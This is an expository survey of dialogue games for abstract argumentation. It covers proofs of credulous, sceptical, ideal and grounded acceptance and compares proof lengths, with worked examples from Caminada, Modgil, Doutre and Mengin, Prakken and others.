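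In *On sceptical vs credulous acceptance for abstract argument systems*, Doutre and Mengin restate a version of the game that has no separate disputes. OPP may attack *any* argument that PRO has put forward so far, using any argument that PRO's arguments do not already attack. PRO must answer OPP's latest attack with a new argument that conflicts with none of its earlier ones. If OPP can no longer move, PRO's arguments form an admissible set, provided that the tested argument does not attack itself. PRO's rule keeps the set conflict-free, and OPP runs out of moves only when the set attacks every argument that attacks it.

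In this form, the trick with A fails during play. After A – B – C – D – G, OPP goes back and attacks A with E. The only reply is F, but PRO has already committed itself to G, which attacks F, so PRO loses. Modgil and Caminada have to look for this conflict afterwards, but here it appears during the game because PRO has a single record for the whole game and cannot start afresh in a new branch.

Doutre and Mengin point out that one could still ask for a winning strategy to see exactly how each argument in the proof is defended against its attackers. Their dialogue is enough to prove membership, but like the three-move dispute about d, it omits the attacks that PRO has incidentally answered.

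### The Socratic discussion

Another version combines a single record with a full answer to every attack. It goes back to Vreeswijk and Prakken (2000), whose *Credulous and Sceptical Argument Games for Preferred Semantics* offered a credulous game for frameworks in general. Its intended uses included automated negotiation, mediating group decisions and intelligent tutoring. *Preferred Semantics as Socratic Discussion*, by Caminada, Dvořák and Vesic, reinterpreted the game as the kind of questioning that Plato attributes to Socrates.

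Socrates lets someone make a claim, draws out what follows from it, and tries to lead the speaker into a contradiction. In the exchange Caminada and colleagues quote, Menexenus says that two men are friends even if only one of them loves the other. Socrates asks whether the man who is loved might not love in return, or might even hate. Menexenus ends up saying that neither is a friend unless both love, and admits that this contradicts his first claim. Socrates never has to defend a theory of friendship of his own. The paper names its players M and S after the two men, with M corresponding to PRO and S to OPP.

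In the game, PRO claims to have a defensible position in which the tested argument is in. OPP names an attacker of that argument, points out that PRO's position must label it out, and asks on what grounds. PRO answers by naming an argument that attacks it. The rules are these:

1. PRO opens with the argument under test.
2. OPP names an attacker of any argument PRO has claimed so far. OPP may not name the same argument twice.
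3. PRO answers with an attacker of the argument OPP has just named. PRO may repeat earlier answers.
4. If any argument appears both among PRO's claims and among the arguments OPP has named, PRO has contradicted itself and OPP wins at once.
5. Otherwise the game continues until a player cannot move, and that player loses.

PRO wins the game for d with the sequence d, c, a, b, a. PRO claims that d is in. OPP points out that c must then be out, and PRO gives a as the reason. OPP points out that b must also be out, since b attacks a, and PRO gives a as the reason again. OPP has now named every attacker of d and of a, so it has no moves left.

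In ordinary Socratic questioning, the speaker can sometimes avoid being led into a contradiction. Caminada and colleagues imagine someone who claims that there will be tax relief. The questioner suggests that this would lead to a budget deficit, that the deficit would bring a fine from the European Union, and that the fine would rule out the tax relief. These steps are only rules of thumb, so the speaker can block the last ones by replying that the EU has stopped fining countries because of a financial crisis. PRO can't do this in the argument game, because the rule that every attacker of an argument labelled "in" must be labelled "out" has no exceptions.

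OPP must be able to return to earlier claims, as a game about c shows. PRO claims c, OPP names a, and PRO answers with b. OPP cannot usefully attack b, because its only attacker is a, which OPP has already named. But b also attacks c, so OPP returns to c and names b. PRO has just asserted b, so OPP wins by contradiction. If OPP could respond only to the latest move, PRO would have won.

Unlike the legal-move rule with POSS(D), these rules let PRO make a claim that conflicts with an earlier one. It is then up to OPP to exploit the mistake, which OPP can always do by naming the claim that attacks PRO's other claim.

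### Why one game won by PRO is a proof

In the games with separate disputes, a single win proves nothing, as the dispute h – f – e showed. In the Socratic game, PRO loses after the same opening. OPP can still name e, which attacks h and which OPP hasn't named yet. This is OPP's only legal move, and it wins. OPP can raise its objections in an unhelpful order, but it can't leave one out, because the game isn't over until OPP has no legal move left.

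Caminada gives the general proof. Suppose PRO has won a game, and label every argument PRO claimed "in", every argument OPP named "out", and all others "undecided". No argument gets both the "in" and "out" labels, or OPP would have won by contradiction. Each "out" argument has an "in" attacker, because PRO answered every one of OPP's moves. All attackers of an "in" argument are "out", because otherwise OPP could have named another attacker and the game would have gone on. The labelling is therefore admissible, and PRO's claims form an admissible set that contains the tested argument. In the game for d, a and d are "in", and b and c are "out".

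For the converse, suppose the tested argument belongs to an admissible set. PRO can then beat any opponent by answering only from that set. Everything OPP can name attacks the set, so the set contains an answer to it. OPP can never name one of PRO's own claims, because members of the set do not attack one another. The ban on repetition makes the game finite.

If PRO wins even one game, the argument belongs to an admissible set, and if the argument belongs to an admissible set, PRO has a winning strategy. PRO can therefore win a game exactly when it has a winning strategy. Caminada and colleagues credit earlier work by Caminada and Wu with the result that one won game is enough to prove membership, and contrast it with Vreeswijk and Prakken's game, which requires a winning strategy. Both formulations accept the same arguments. The later paper *Discussion Games for Preferred Semantics of Abstract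 Dialectical Frameworks* obtains a corresponding result for a generalisation of Dung's frameworks that can also express relations other than attack.

Caminada considers it odd to ask for a whole winning strategy, because in everyday life we try to convince someone in a single discussion, by the end of which they should have heard enough. This is a fair point about explanation, but PRO still has to deal with all the attacks in the Socratic game. OPP raises, in one discussion, the objections that would each open a separate branch in a tree, and PRO's answers to all of them must be consistent with each other.

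A loss for PRO is less informative than a win, because PRO can lose even when the tested argument belongs to a preferred extension. In another example from Caminada and colleagues, the tested argument has two attackers. PRO can answer one of them in two ways, but one of these answers conflicts with the only possible answer to the other attacker. PRO will lose if it picks the conflicting answer, but with the alternative it wins whatever OPP does. Showing that an argument belongs to no preferred extension therefore requires ruling out every way PRO could have played. An early surrender by OPP is equally weak evidence in PRO's favour, since the proof depends on OPP having no legal move left.

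### How many moves PRO needs

The length of a game won by PRO follows directly from the rules. OPP cannot repeat itself, so each of its moves names a different argument that PRO's position rejects. PRO makes the opening move and then answers each of OPP's moves once. If OPP names r arguments in all, OPP has made r moves and PRO r + 1, which gives

length = 2r + 1

For d, PRO's position rejects c and b, so r = 2 and the game takes five moves, as above. For g, it rejects only f, and the game g, f, e takes three moves. For e, PRO wins with its opening move alone.

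PRO can often predict the length before the game starts. Caminada and colleagues prove that if PRO answers only from an admissible set with as few attackers as possible, every game has 2r + 1 moves, where r is the number of those attackers, whatever order OPP chooses. The prediction can fail if the set has more attackers than necessary. The preferred extension {a, d, e, g} has three attackers, b, c and f, but a game about d still needs only five moves rather than seven, because PRO never needs g and so OPP never gets a chance to name f.

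The position PRO defends can affect how many moves it needs to win. Suppose we add to the running example an argument m that attacks c and has no attackers. PRO can still answer c with a and win in five moves, but it wins in three if it answers with m. A system that has to convince a human user would do better to choose m. Such a choice may be hard to find in large frameworks, because even checking that a given admissible set has the fewest attackers is coNP-complete. This means that probably no method can do it quickly for every framework.

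## Proving that an argument belongs to every preferred extension

The set {a, d} shows that d belongs to some preferred extension, but another preferred extension might conflict with {a, d} and leave d out. To prove sceptical acceptance, PRO must rule out every defensible position that excludes d.

One could list all the preferred extensions and look for d in each. Doutre and Mengin observe that each extension is at first a reason to doubt d, and then a reason to accept it if d is found there. But the list can be very long. Twenty separate pairs of arguments that attack each other, as a and b do, produce more than a million preferred extensions, since each pair doubles the number. The games below are meant to settle the question with smaller sets.

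### Looking for a defensible attacker

The simplest way for OPP to show that some preferred extension excludes an argument is to defend one of the argument's attackers. OPP takes PRO's role in the credulous game and tries to prove that the attacker belongs to some preferred extension. If the attacker belongs to one, that extension cannot also contain the argument under test. This works against a, because b – a – b proves b, but it fails against d, because d's only attacker, c, belongs to no preferred extension.

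Vreeswijk and Prakken restricted their 2000 sceptical game to frameworks in which every preferred extension is *stable*, meaning that it attacks every argument outside it. In these frameworks, checking the attackers of an argument x is enough, because any preferred extension that omits x must attack x and so must contain one of its attackers. The running example is such a framework.

In other frameworks, the test can accept an argument that some preferred extension leaves out. Suppose we add two arguments, u and v, to the running example. Argument a attacks u, and u attacks both itself and v. The preferred extensions are now {a, d, e, g, v} and {b, d, e, g}. The second leaves out v because nothing in it attacks u. The test still accepts v, because OPP would have to defend an attacker of v, and the only one, u, attacks itself. Doutre and Mengin point out this problem and add that it cannot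 arise in frameworks without attack cycles of odd length. Here, u's attack on itself is a cycle of length one.

### The lemma on compatible sets

A test for all finite frameworks has to consider whole positions. Call two admissible sets *compatible* if no member of one attacks a member of the other. Modgil and Caminada state the following lemma:

x is in every preferred extension ⇔ for every admissible set B, there is an admissible set A that contains x and is compatible with B

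To prove this, suppose first that x is in every preferred extension, and take any admissible set B. Some preferred extension contains B, and it also contains x, so it can serve as A. Conversely, suppose the condition on the right holds, and take any preferred extension E. Since E is admissible, some admissible set A contains x and is compatible with E. The union of E and A is then admissible, because it is conflict-free and each set defends its own members. Since E is a maximal admissible set, it must contain A, and therefore x.

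Therefore, x fails the test exactly when some admissible set conflicts with *every* admissible set that contains x. Modgil and Caminada call such a set a *block*. In the running example, {b} is a block for a but not for d, because {b} is compatible with {b, d}.

The lemma also helps to explain why sceptical acceptance is harder to decide than credulous acceptance. One admissible set containing the argument is enough to prove credulous acceptance, and that set can be checked quickly. Sceptical acceptance requires a suitable A for every possible B. Doutre and Mengin cite results that credulous acceptance is NP-complete and sceptical acceptance is Π₂ᵖ-complete, one level higher in the standard ranking of hard problems.

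### A game played with whole positions

Modgil and Caminada turn the lemma into a game in which each move is an admissible set instead of a single argument. PRO opens with a set that contains the argument under test, and OPP tries to build a block. They give six rules:

1. Every set PRO offers must contain the argument under test.
2. Each reply by PRO must be compatible with the set OPP has just offered.
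3. Each reply by OPP must attack the set PRO has just offered.
4. Within a branch of the game, each new set OPP offers must include all of its previous one.
5. Both players may backtrack and try different replies.
6. OPP wins if it can make the last move, and otherwise PRO wins.

A branch ends when PRO can find no compatible set, which means OPP has built a block, or when OPP cannot enlarge its set as the rules require without contradicting itself. OPP needs only one block, so PRO wins only if OPP has no alternatives left to try.

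In the game for d, PRO opens with {a, d}. OPP replies with {b}, which attacks a, and PRO answers with {b, d}. OPP would now have to add something to {b} that attacks b or d. The only candidates are a and c, but both conflict with b. Backtracking does not help OPP, because every admissible set that attacks {a, d} contains b and PRO can answer each of them with {b, d}, so PRO wins.

In the game for a, PRO opens with {a} and OPP again replies with {b}. PRO then needs an admissible set that contains a and is compatible with {b}, but a and b attack each other, so OPP wins after a single move. PRO also loses for c, f and h because no admissible set contains any of them, so PRO cannot open. PRO wins for e by opening with {e} and for g by opening with {e, g}, since OPP has no reply to either.

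None of these games needs the fourth rule. A simplified version of an example from Doutre and Mengin does. Argument w attacks t, and both p and r attack w. In addition, p and q attack each other, and so do r and s. A position can therefore include t if it includes p or r. The game for t goes as follows:

| Move | Player | Set | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PRO | {p, t} | p defends t against w |
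| 2 | OPP | {q} | q attacks p |
| 3 | PRO | {r, t} | r also defends t, and does not conflict with q |
| 4 | OPP | {q, s} | s attacks r, while q still rules out p |

PRO has no reply, and the preferred extension {q, s, w} does leave out t. If OPP could offer only {q} or {s}, PRO could always answer. OPP wins because it keeps its objection to the first defence while adding an objection to the second.

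The lemma guarantees the right result in any finite framework. If a block exists, OPP can offer it at once and PRO has no answer. If none exists, PRO can always answer. Each new OPP set must attack a PRO set that was compatible with OPP's previous set, so OPP's sets keep growing and OPP eventually runs out of moves. Modgil and Caminada describe the procedure as correct in concept but inefficient, because the players must find the admissible sets themselves. They also limit it to frameworks in which each argument has finitely many attackers. Without that limit, the procedure needs a further condition to ensure that the search eventually reaches every possibility.

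### Sets as arguments, and proof by cases

The game draws on two earlier procedures. In theirs, from 2004, Doutre and Mengin treat each admissible set as an argument in a second framework. A set X attacks a set Y there in two cases:

- Y contains x and X does not, and some member of X attacks a member of Y.
- X contains x and Y does not, and X includes all of Y.

In the game for d, {b} attacks {a, d} in the first way, and {b, d} attacks {b} in the second. Doutre and Mengin prove that x is in every preferred extension exactly when some admissible set containing x is credulously accepted in the second framework. Any credulous game can therefore be used both to find admissible sets and to argue about them. They also prove that if x is in every preferred extension, PRO can open with any admissible set containing x and still defend x successfully.

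Irrelevant arguments can get into the game. For example, OPP could attack {a, d} with {b, e}, and PRO would have to answer with {b, d, e}, although e has nothing to do with d. Doutre and Mengin therefore let OPP use only the smallest admissible sets that attack one of PRO's sets, and unions of these. The unions are needed for cases like {q, s}.

Dung and Thang's 2007 procedure, as Modgil and Caminada describe it, instead has two steps. The first constructs a *base* for x, which is a collection of admissible sets, each containing x, such that every preferred extension that contains x includes at least one of them. The second checks whether the base is *complete*, which means that *every* preferred extension includes one of its sets. A base is incomplete exactly when some preferred extension attacks all the sets in it.

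For d, the sets {a, d} and {b, d} form a complete base. For a, the single set {a} is a base, but it is incomplete because {b, d, e, g} attacks it. A complete base is a proof by cases. It shows a reader who doubts d that one can accept either a or b, and that d holds in both cases. This is probably the clearest explanation any of these procedures gives, at least when there are few cases.

Software that only has to return an answer can look for a counterexample directly. *Skeptical Preferred Reasoning via Reducts in Abstract Argumentation* (Bengel, Sander and Thimm, 2025) describes a program that searches through *complete extensions*, which are admissible sets that contain every argument they defend. The program considers only the argument under test and those from which a chain of attacks leads to it. For d, these are a, b, c and d, whose only non-empty complete extensions are {a, d} and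 {b, d}. Both contain d, so the program can accept d without further search. For a, only a and b remain, and the program finds the counterexample {b}, which attacks a. In their experiments, the program was significantly faster than the leading alternatives on most test problems.

### A game that needs perfect play

Shams and Oren (2016) return to moves about single arguments in *A Two-Phase Dialogue Game for Skeptical Preferred Semantics*. In the first phase, OPP has to describe a complete labelling in which the tested argument is not labelled *in*. PRO asks for the label of that argument, then for the labels of its attackers, their attackers and so on, without repeating a question. OPP loses if it labels the tested argument *in* or breaks the rules for assigning *in*, *out* and *undecided*.

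If OPP survives, PRO can try to show that the labelling accepts too little to correspond to a preferred extension. PRO picks an argument that OPP left undecided and relabels it "in". OPP asks about that argument's undecided attackers, PRO gives them new labels, and they continue in the same way. PRO wins if the resulting labelling obeys all the rules. If OPP left nothing undecided, OPP wins immediately.

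In the game for d, OPP has to leave a, b, c and d undecided, because d is in under the other two complete labellings. PRO then wins in the second phase by labelling d in, c out, a in and b out. In the game for a, OPP labels a out and b in, and wins because no argument is left undecided.

But OPP could also have left both a and b undecided, which is a legal complete labelling, so OPP survives the first phase. PRO then labels a in and b out, and wins the game for an argument that is not in every preferred extension. In the second phase of the game for d, PRO could also make a mistake by labelling both a and b out, which breaks the rules and loses a game it should have won.

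Shams and Oren's theorem is about winning strategies, so these games do not contradict it. PRO has a winning strategy exactly when the argument is in every preferred extension. But a single game gives the right verdict only if both sides play perfectly, and this dependence on strong play also matters for AI debate. Here, OPP's mistake about a led to a false proof, and PRO's mistake about d kept PRO from completing a valid one. Dung and Thang's *A Unified Framework for Representation and Development of Dialectical Proof Procedures* states the general point that the soundness of a dispute depends on OPP's moves and its completeness on PRO's.

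Shams and Oren remove the need for perfect play by adding an outer game, which repeats the two phases with alternative labellings until both players are satisfied with the outcome. One run of the basic game takes time proportional to the number of arguments, but the outer game may need many runs. OPP's best strategy is to start from a preferred labelling, though Shams and Oren concede that finding one may be computationally infeasible.

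They designed the game to explain verdicts to human users and consider it more intuitive than its predecessors. Caminada's survey omits the sceptical games of Doutre and Mengin and of Dung and Thang because he saw no link between them and natural discussion. People who doubt a recommendation usually have one objection in mind, and few would reply with a complete alternative position.

### Claims and the ideal extension

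Testing one argument at a time can also be too strict. Suppose two facts cannot both be true, but a certain conclusion follows from either. Arioua and Croitoru (2016), in *A Dialectical Proof Theory for Universal Acceptance in Coherent Logic-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, show that every extension then contains an argument for the conclusion, but no single argument for it is in all of them. Both arguments would fail in a sceptical game. In their game, PRO can therefore support the conclusion with one argument after another, and OPP must assemble a defensible set that attacks all of them. They limit the game to finite frameworks in which preferred and stable extensions coincide.

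Others may find sceptical acceptance too lax. Every preferred extension contains d, but defending d requires accepting one of two conflicting arguments, a or b. *Ideal semantics*, which Caminada credits to Dung and colleagues (2007), excludes arguments like d. An admissible set is *ideal* if every preferred extension includes all of it, and the largest such set is the *ideal extension*. *Parametric Properties of Ideal Semantics* explains that, to be in the ideal extension, an argument must belong to an admissible set whose members are *all* sceptically accepted. Any admissible set containing d also contains a or b, and neither is sceptically accepted, so d is not in the ideal extension, which is {e, g}.

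In this example the ideal extension equals the grounded one, but in others it can be larger. If p and q attack each other and q also attacks itself, the grounded extension is empty because both arguments are attacked. The only preferred extension is {p}, so {p} is also the ideal extension.

Caminada tests for ideal acceptance by playing the Socratic game in two phases. In the first, PRO wins a game for the argument under test, which produces an admissible set. In the second, someone tries to defend each argument that OPP named in the first. If any of these defences succeeds, PRO's set is not ideal. This check is enough because an ideal set is an admissible set that no other admissible set attacks, and OPP has by then named every attacker of PRO's set.

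For d, PRO wins the first phase with the moves d, c, a, b, a, which give the set {a, d}, and OPP names c and b along the way. In the second phase, b can be defended with the moves b, a, b, so {a, d} fails. PRO can try again with {b, d}, but a can then be defended in the same way, so that set fails too. For g, OPP names only f in the first phase, and nobody can defend f against e, so {e, g} passes.

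If PRO fails in the second phase, that rules out only the set PRO chose. If the framework also contained m, an unattacked argument that attacks c, PRO could fail with {a, d} and still succeed with {d, m}. PRO must therefore win the first game with a position that also succeeds in the second, and may have to try several.

### Different standards for beliefs and actions

Each of these tests applies one standard to every argument. In *Combining sceptical epistemic reasoning with credulous practical reasoning*, Prakken argues that the right standard can depend on the type of question. His example is John, a lecturer who wants to finish a paper on Friday but has promised to give a talk in a remote town that day. He cannot work while driving or on the bus, so he must choose between them, and either choice is reasonable. Then Bob tells him about a train on which he could work, but Mary says there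 will be a rail strike, which Bob does not believe. John has no reason to trust one friend more than the other, so Prakken thinks it would be irrational for him to plan on a train that may not run.

Prakken therefore uses grounded semantics for arguments about beliefs and credulous preferred semantics for arguments about actions. His definition removes every argument that a belief argument attacks, unless the grounded extension counters that attack. The acceptable positions are the preferred extensions of the remaining arguments. Choosing between actions can be a matter of preference, but the beliefs behind each option must meet the stricter standard of grounded semantics.

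The game's rules depend on whether an argument is about actions or beliefs. Suppose PRO proposes driving to the talk and OPP objects that John should stay at home and write. PRO can repeat its proposal, as in the credulous game, and win. If PRO instead proposes taking the train, OPP cites the strike, PRO cites Bob's denial, and OPP cites the strike again. PRO then loses because it may not repeat Bob's denial, which is an argument about beliefs.

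The burden of proof can also move to OPP. If PRO proposes driving and OPP replies that John should take the train, PRO can cite the strike. OPP now relies on a disputed belief, so the ban on repetition applies to OPP. Prakken added this switch in a corrected version of the paper because the soundness and completeness theorem in the original did not hold. With the correction, PRO has a winning strategy exactly when the argument belongs to at least one of the acceptable positions.

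Trevor Bench-Capon objected that someone whose every option rests on disputed beliefs could not rationally do anything. Prakken considers two solutions. John could calculate expected utilities, but often he won't have the probabilities he needs. Or the system could present every defensible option and let him choose, but this would treat a disagreement about facts like a conflict between aims. John can phone the railway company to find out about the strike, but there may be no further fact that settles whether he should prefer the paper to the talk. Prakken accepts that the best combination depends on the setting. He suggests that his combination suits law, where the parties must prove the facts of a case but the same facts may support alternative legal consequences.

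## How long a proof gets and how to shorten it

A winning strategy can contain far more moves than distinct arguments, because each dispute starts again from the tested argument. This happened on a small scale in the grounded proof of k, where PRO used e in both disputes. In larger frameworks, PRO may have to use the same argument thousands of times.

Caminada demonstrates this with a family of frameworks that he credits to Mikołaj Podlaszewski. Each has an argument A, which PRO wants to prove, an unattacked argument D, and two chains of arguments, B1 to Bn and C1 to Cn, where n is odd. The attacks are as follows:

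- B1 and C1 attack A
- each later argument in a chain attacks the one before it, so B2 attacks B1, B3 attacks B2, and so on
- each odd-numbered argument from B3 and C3 onwards also attacks the argument before it in the *other* chain, so B3 attacks C2 and C3 attacks B2
- D attacks Bn and Cn

For n = 3, PRO's winning strategy in the grounded game is this tree:

```
A (PRO)
├── B1 (OPP)
│   └── B2 (PRO)
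│       ├── B3 (OPP)
│       │   └── D (PRO)
│       └── C3 (OPP)
│           └── D (PRO)
└── C1 (OPP)
    └── C2 (PRO)
        ├── B3 (OPP)
        │   └── D (PRO)
        └── C3 (OPP)
            └── D (PRO)
```

OPP can choose between two attackers at each of its turns, and the strategy has to cover both. A dispute contains (n + 1)/2 turns by OPP, so there are 2^((n+1)/2) disputes. To count the moves, note that the tree contains 2 moves at OPP's first turn, 4 at its second, and so on, and that PRO answers each of them once. With the opening move, this makes

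1 + 2 × (2 + 4 + … + 2^((n+1)/2)) = 2^((n+5)/2) − 3

| n | Arguments in the framework | Disputes in the strategy | Moves in the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 13 |
| 9 | 20 | 32 | 125 |
| 21 | 44 | 2,048 | 8,189 |

Increasing n by 2 adds only four arguments but doubles the number of disputes. PRO can't avoid this by playing better, because each of OPP's arguments has only one attacker. Caminada points out that the same family causes exponential growth in Modgil and Caminada's game for preferred semantics and in a tree-based game for ideal semantics, because both also require a whole strategy.

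Almost all of this is repetition. At n = 21, PRO plays D 2,048 times, and each time OPP has no answer. In a conversation, OPP would accept D once and PRO would not need to repeat it.

### The Grounded Discussion Game

The Grounded Discussion Game lets OPP express agreement as well as doubt. Caminada's *A Discussion Protocol for Grounded Semantics (proofs)* defines four kinds of move, three of which belong to OPP.

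| Move | Player | Meaning | When it is legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "x has to be the case" | PRO | Every complete labelling labels x in | It opens the game, or x attacks the argument that OPP has just said can be the case |
| "y can be the case" | OPP | At least one complete labelling labels y in or undecided | y attacks PRO's latest claim that OPP has not conceded, OPP has not retracted y, and the immediately preceding move was not of this kind |
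| "I concede x" | OPP | OPP now agrees that x has to be the case | PRO has claimed x, and OPP has retracted every attacker of x |
| "I retract y" | OPP | OPP gives up the claim that y can be the case | OPP has said that y can be the case, and has conceded an attacker of y |

OPP must concede or retract as soon as the rules allow, before either player makes any other move, and does so only once for each argument.

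The game stops as soon as the players use the same argument twice in moves of the first two kinds. If PRO claims an argument twice, or OPP raises one twice, the discussion is circular, which PRO is responsible for preventing. If PRO claims an argument that OPP also raises, PRO has contradicted itself. Otherwise the game ends when nobody has a legal move. PRO wins if OPP has conceded the tested argument, and OPP wins if not.

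In the running example, PRO proves g in six moves. PRO claims g, OPP says that f can be the case, and PRO claims e. Nothing attacks e, so OPP concedes e, retracts f and concedes g. If PRO tries to prove a, OPP says that b can be the case, and PRO's only reply is to claim a again, which ends the game in OPP's favour.

PRO loses the game for h even if OPP starts with the weaker attack, f. PRO claims h, OPP raises f, and PRO responds by claiming e. OPP then concedes e and retracts f, but e also attacks h. Since PRO has just claimed e, the game stops and PRO loses. The standard grounded game would have needed a second dispute to expose the problem.

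### The game at n = 3

The proof of A from Caminada's family now fits into a single discussion:

| Move | Player | Content | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PRO | A has to be the case | Opening claim |
| 2 | OPP | B1 can be the case | B1 attacks A |
| 3 | PRO | B2 has to be the case | B2 attacks B1 |
| 4 | OPP | B3 can be the case | B3 attacks B2 |
| 5 | PRO | D has to be the case | D attacks B3 |
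| 6 | OPP | Concedes D | Nothing attacks D |
| 7 | OPP | Retracts B3 | D attacks B3 |
| 8 | OPP | C3 can be the case | C3 also attacks B2 |
| 9 | OPP | Retracts C3 | D attacks C3, and OPP has conceded D |
| 10 | OPP | Concedes B2 | OPP has retracted both its attackers |
| 11 | OPP | Retracts B1 | B2 attacks B1 |
| 12 | OPP | C1 can be the case | C1 also attacks A |
| 13 | PRO | C2 has to be the case | C2 attacks C1 |
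| 14 | OPP | Concedes C2 | OPP has already retracted B3 and C3 |
| 15 | OPP | Retracts C1 | C2 attacks C1 |
| 16 | OPP | Concedes A | OPP has retracted both its attackers |

The saving occurs at move 14. In the tree, the players would have to repeat B3, C3 and D below C2. Here OPP has already given up B3 and C3, so it has no objection left to C2.

Each argument occurs in exactly two moves. PRO claims A, D and the even-numbered arguments in the chains, and OPP later concedes them. OPP raises the odd-numbered ones and later retracts them. There are 2n + 2 arguments, so the game takes

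2 × (2n + 2) = 4n + 4 moves

This gives 16 moves at n = 3, 40 at n = 9 and 88 at n = 21. At n = 3 the tree is shorter, with 13 moves, because half the moves in the discussion are concessions and retractions. By n = 5 the discussion is shorter, with 24 moves to the tree's 29, and at n = 21 it is about a ninetieth of the tree's length.

### Why one win is enough

A concession depends on earlier retractions, and a retraction depends on an earlier concession, so the process can only start with an argument that has no attackers. OPP therefore cannot concede an argument without grounds, and PRO cannot obtain a concession by arguing in a circle.

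Caminada proves this using strong admissibility, which requires that each argument in a set have a defence that does not rely on that argument. At every point in the game, the proof labels the arguments OPP has conceded "in", those it has retracted "out", and all others "undecided". Before OPP concedes or retracts anything, every argument is undecided, and this labelling is trivially strongly admissible. Each concession adds an "in" argument whose attackers are all already "out", and each retraction adds an "out" argument that has an "in" attacker, so neither step can introduce a circular defence. If OPP ends up conceding the tested argument, that argument belongs to a strongly admissible set and therefore to the grounded extension.

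If PRO loses, the argument may still be in the grounded extension, because PRO may have chosen the wrong reply. This can happen in the framework that illustrated the strictness rule, where q attacks p, both r and s attack q, and q attacks r. Suppose PRO claims p and OPP raises q. If PRO replies with r, OPP can raise q again, and the repetition ends the game. In the standard game PRO could still recover by playing s, but in this game it has to pick s the first time.

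PRO can choose its reply using the min-max numbering from the proof of the standard game. Here s gets 1, q gets 2, and p and r both get 3, so PRO picks s if it always replies with the lowest-numbered argument labelled in.

This policy works because, once PRO has claimed an argument, everything the players bring up has a lower number until OPP concedes that argument, so it cannot come up again before then. After the concession, PRO never needs it as a reply, because OPP has to immediately retract any argument that the conceded argument attacks.

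OPP could defeat this policy if it could return to an older claim before settling the latest one. Suppose n = 5 and the players have reached A, B1, B2, B3 and B4. If OPP could now return to A and raise C1, PRO would have to answer with C2. OPP could then raise B3 again, since B3 attacks C2 as well as B2, and PRO would lose despite having made no mistake. The rule that OPP must challenge PRO's *latest* unconceded claim prevents this.

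The policy guarantees that PRO wins, but not that it wins as quickly as possible. In one of Caminada's examples, PRO can answer an attack with either of two arguments. The first has four attackers, and the same unattacked argument defeats them all. The second has only one attacker, but PRO needs a longer chain of replies to deal with it. The policy selects the first argument because it has the lower number, and the game takes 16 moves, when it would take 14 with the second. This happens because the numbers measure how deep a defence goes, while the length of the game depends on how many arguments the defence involves. Caminada conjectures that PRO would get the shortest game by applying the policy to the smallest strongly admissible labelling in which the tested argument is in.

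A program can record which arguments the players have claimed, raised, conceded and retracted, and count how many attackers of each argument OPP has retracted. Caminada estimates that computing a whole game then takes on the order of N³ steps for a framework of N arguments, assuming the program already has the numbering.

### A game that depends on OPP's choices

An earlier attempt to shorten grounded proofs, *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue* (2012), had a different weakness. Caminada and Podlaszewski wanted to connect Dung's frameworks to research on dialogue, in which each player has a *commitment store* recording what the player has accepted so far. In their game, PRO claims that an argument is in, OPP asks why, and PRO gives a reason. To show that an argument is in, PRO has to list *all* its attackers as out, while a single attacker that is in is enough to show that an argument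 is out. OPP asks about one argument at a time and concedes a point only when it has already accepted a sufficient reason for it.

To keep PRO from arguing in circles, the game does not let it give a reason that contains an *open issue*, meaning an argument that PRO has committed to but OPP has not. If PRO claims that a is in because b is out, it cannot then say that b is out because a is in.

This rule sometimes blocks a good defence. In a simplified version of an example from Caminada's 2015 paper, V attacks W, W attacks X, X attacks Y and Y attacks Z, and W also attacks Z. Nothing attacks V, so V, X and Z are in the grounded extension. PRO claims Z, and when OPP asks why, PRO says that W and Y are both out.

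If OPP asks about W first, PRO answers that V is in. OPP has to concede V and then accept that W is out. When OPP asks about Y, PRO gives X as the reason. OPP has already accepted that X's only attacker, W, is out, so it must accept X too, and PRO wins.

If OPP asks about Y first, PRO again gives X as the reason. But when OPP asks why X is in, PRO would have to answer that W is out, and it can't because W is still an open issue. PRO has no legal move and loses, although it has made no mistake. In the Grounded Discussion Game, PRO can win whichever attacker OPP raises first.

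| | Standard grounded game | Caminada and Podlaszewski's game | Grounded Discussion Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one win prove the argument? | No, PRO needs a whole strategy | Yes | Yes |
| Can PRO always win for an argument in the grounded extension? | Yes | No, it may depend on what OPP asks | Yes |
| How long is a proof? | Can be exponential | Linear | Linear |
| Who brings up the attackers of PRO's arguments? | OPP | PRO | OPP |

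OPP's cooperation matters only for completeness here. Caminada and Podlaszewski state that an argument is in the grounded extension exactly when PRO wins *at least one* game about it, so OPP can prevent a proof by being unhelpful but cannot make a false proof possible by cooperating. Relying on OPP's cooperation is still a serious defect in a system that has to explain its conclusions, because the user decides which question to ask next. Caminada also finds it unnatural that PRO must list the objections to its own position.

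The Socratic game for preferred semantics combines the same advantages as the Grounded Discussion Game, and its proofs are linear in length too.

### Short defences and long rebuttals

These results concern proofs that an argument *is* acceptable. Proving that it is not can take much longer. Dunne and Bench-Capon (2001), in *Two Party Immediate Response Disputes*, analysed both kinds of proof using a precise version of Vreeswijk and Prakken's credulous game. "Immediate response" means that the players normally attack each other's latest argument. There are three kinds of move:

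- **Counter.** A player attacks the other's latest argument. PRO may not use an argument that conflicts with those it is defending, and OPP may not use one that PRO's arguments already attack.
- **Backup.** If OPP has no attack on PRO's latest argument, it returns to the most recent of PRO's arguments that it can attack in a new way. PRO keeps all its commitments.
- **Retract.** If PRO has no answer, it withdraws everything except the tested argument and starts again. From then on it may not adopt any set of arguments that contains the whole set it has just abandoned.

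PRO wins when OPP runs out of moves, which Dunne and Bench-Capon call a *successful defence*. OPP wins with a *successful rebuttal* when PRO cannot answer and has nothing left to retract. Since PRO can always correct a bad choice by retracting, every completed dispute about a given argument has the same winner. A single dispute is therefore enough to show either that the argument can be defended or that it cannot, unlike in the Socratic game. The drawback is that a dispute may go on for a very long time.

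Dunne and Bench-Capon define the *dispute complexity* of an argument as the number of moves in the shortest completed dispute about it, not counting the opening claim. If the argument belongs to some preferred extension, its *rank* is the smallest number of other arguments that PRO must add to it to form an admissible set. They prove that

dispute complexity = 2 × rank

PRO needs to play each added argument only once, in reply to one attack by OPP. The rank of d is 1, because adding a gives the admissible set {a, d}, and the shortest dispute is c, a. For A in Caminada's family, PRO must add D and all the even-numbered arguments in the chains, n in total, so the shortest dispute has 2n moves, or 42 at n = 21. A short defence can still be hard to find, because credulous acceptance is NP-complete.

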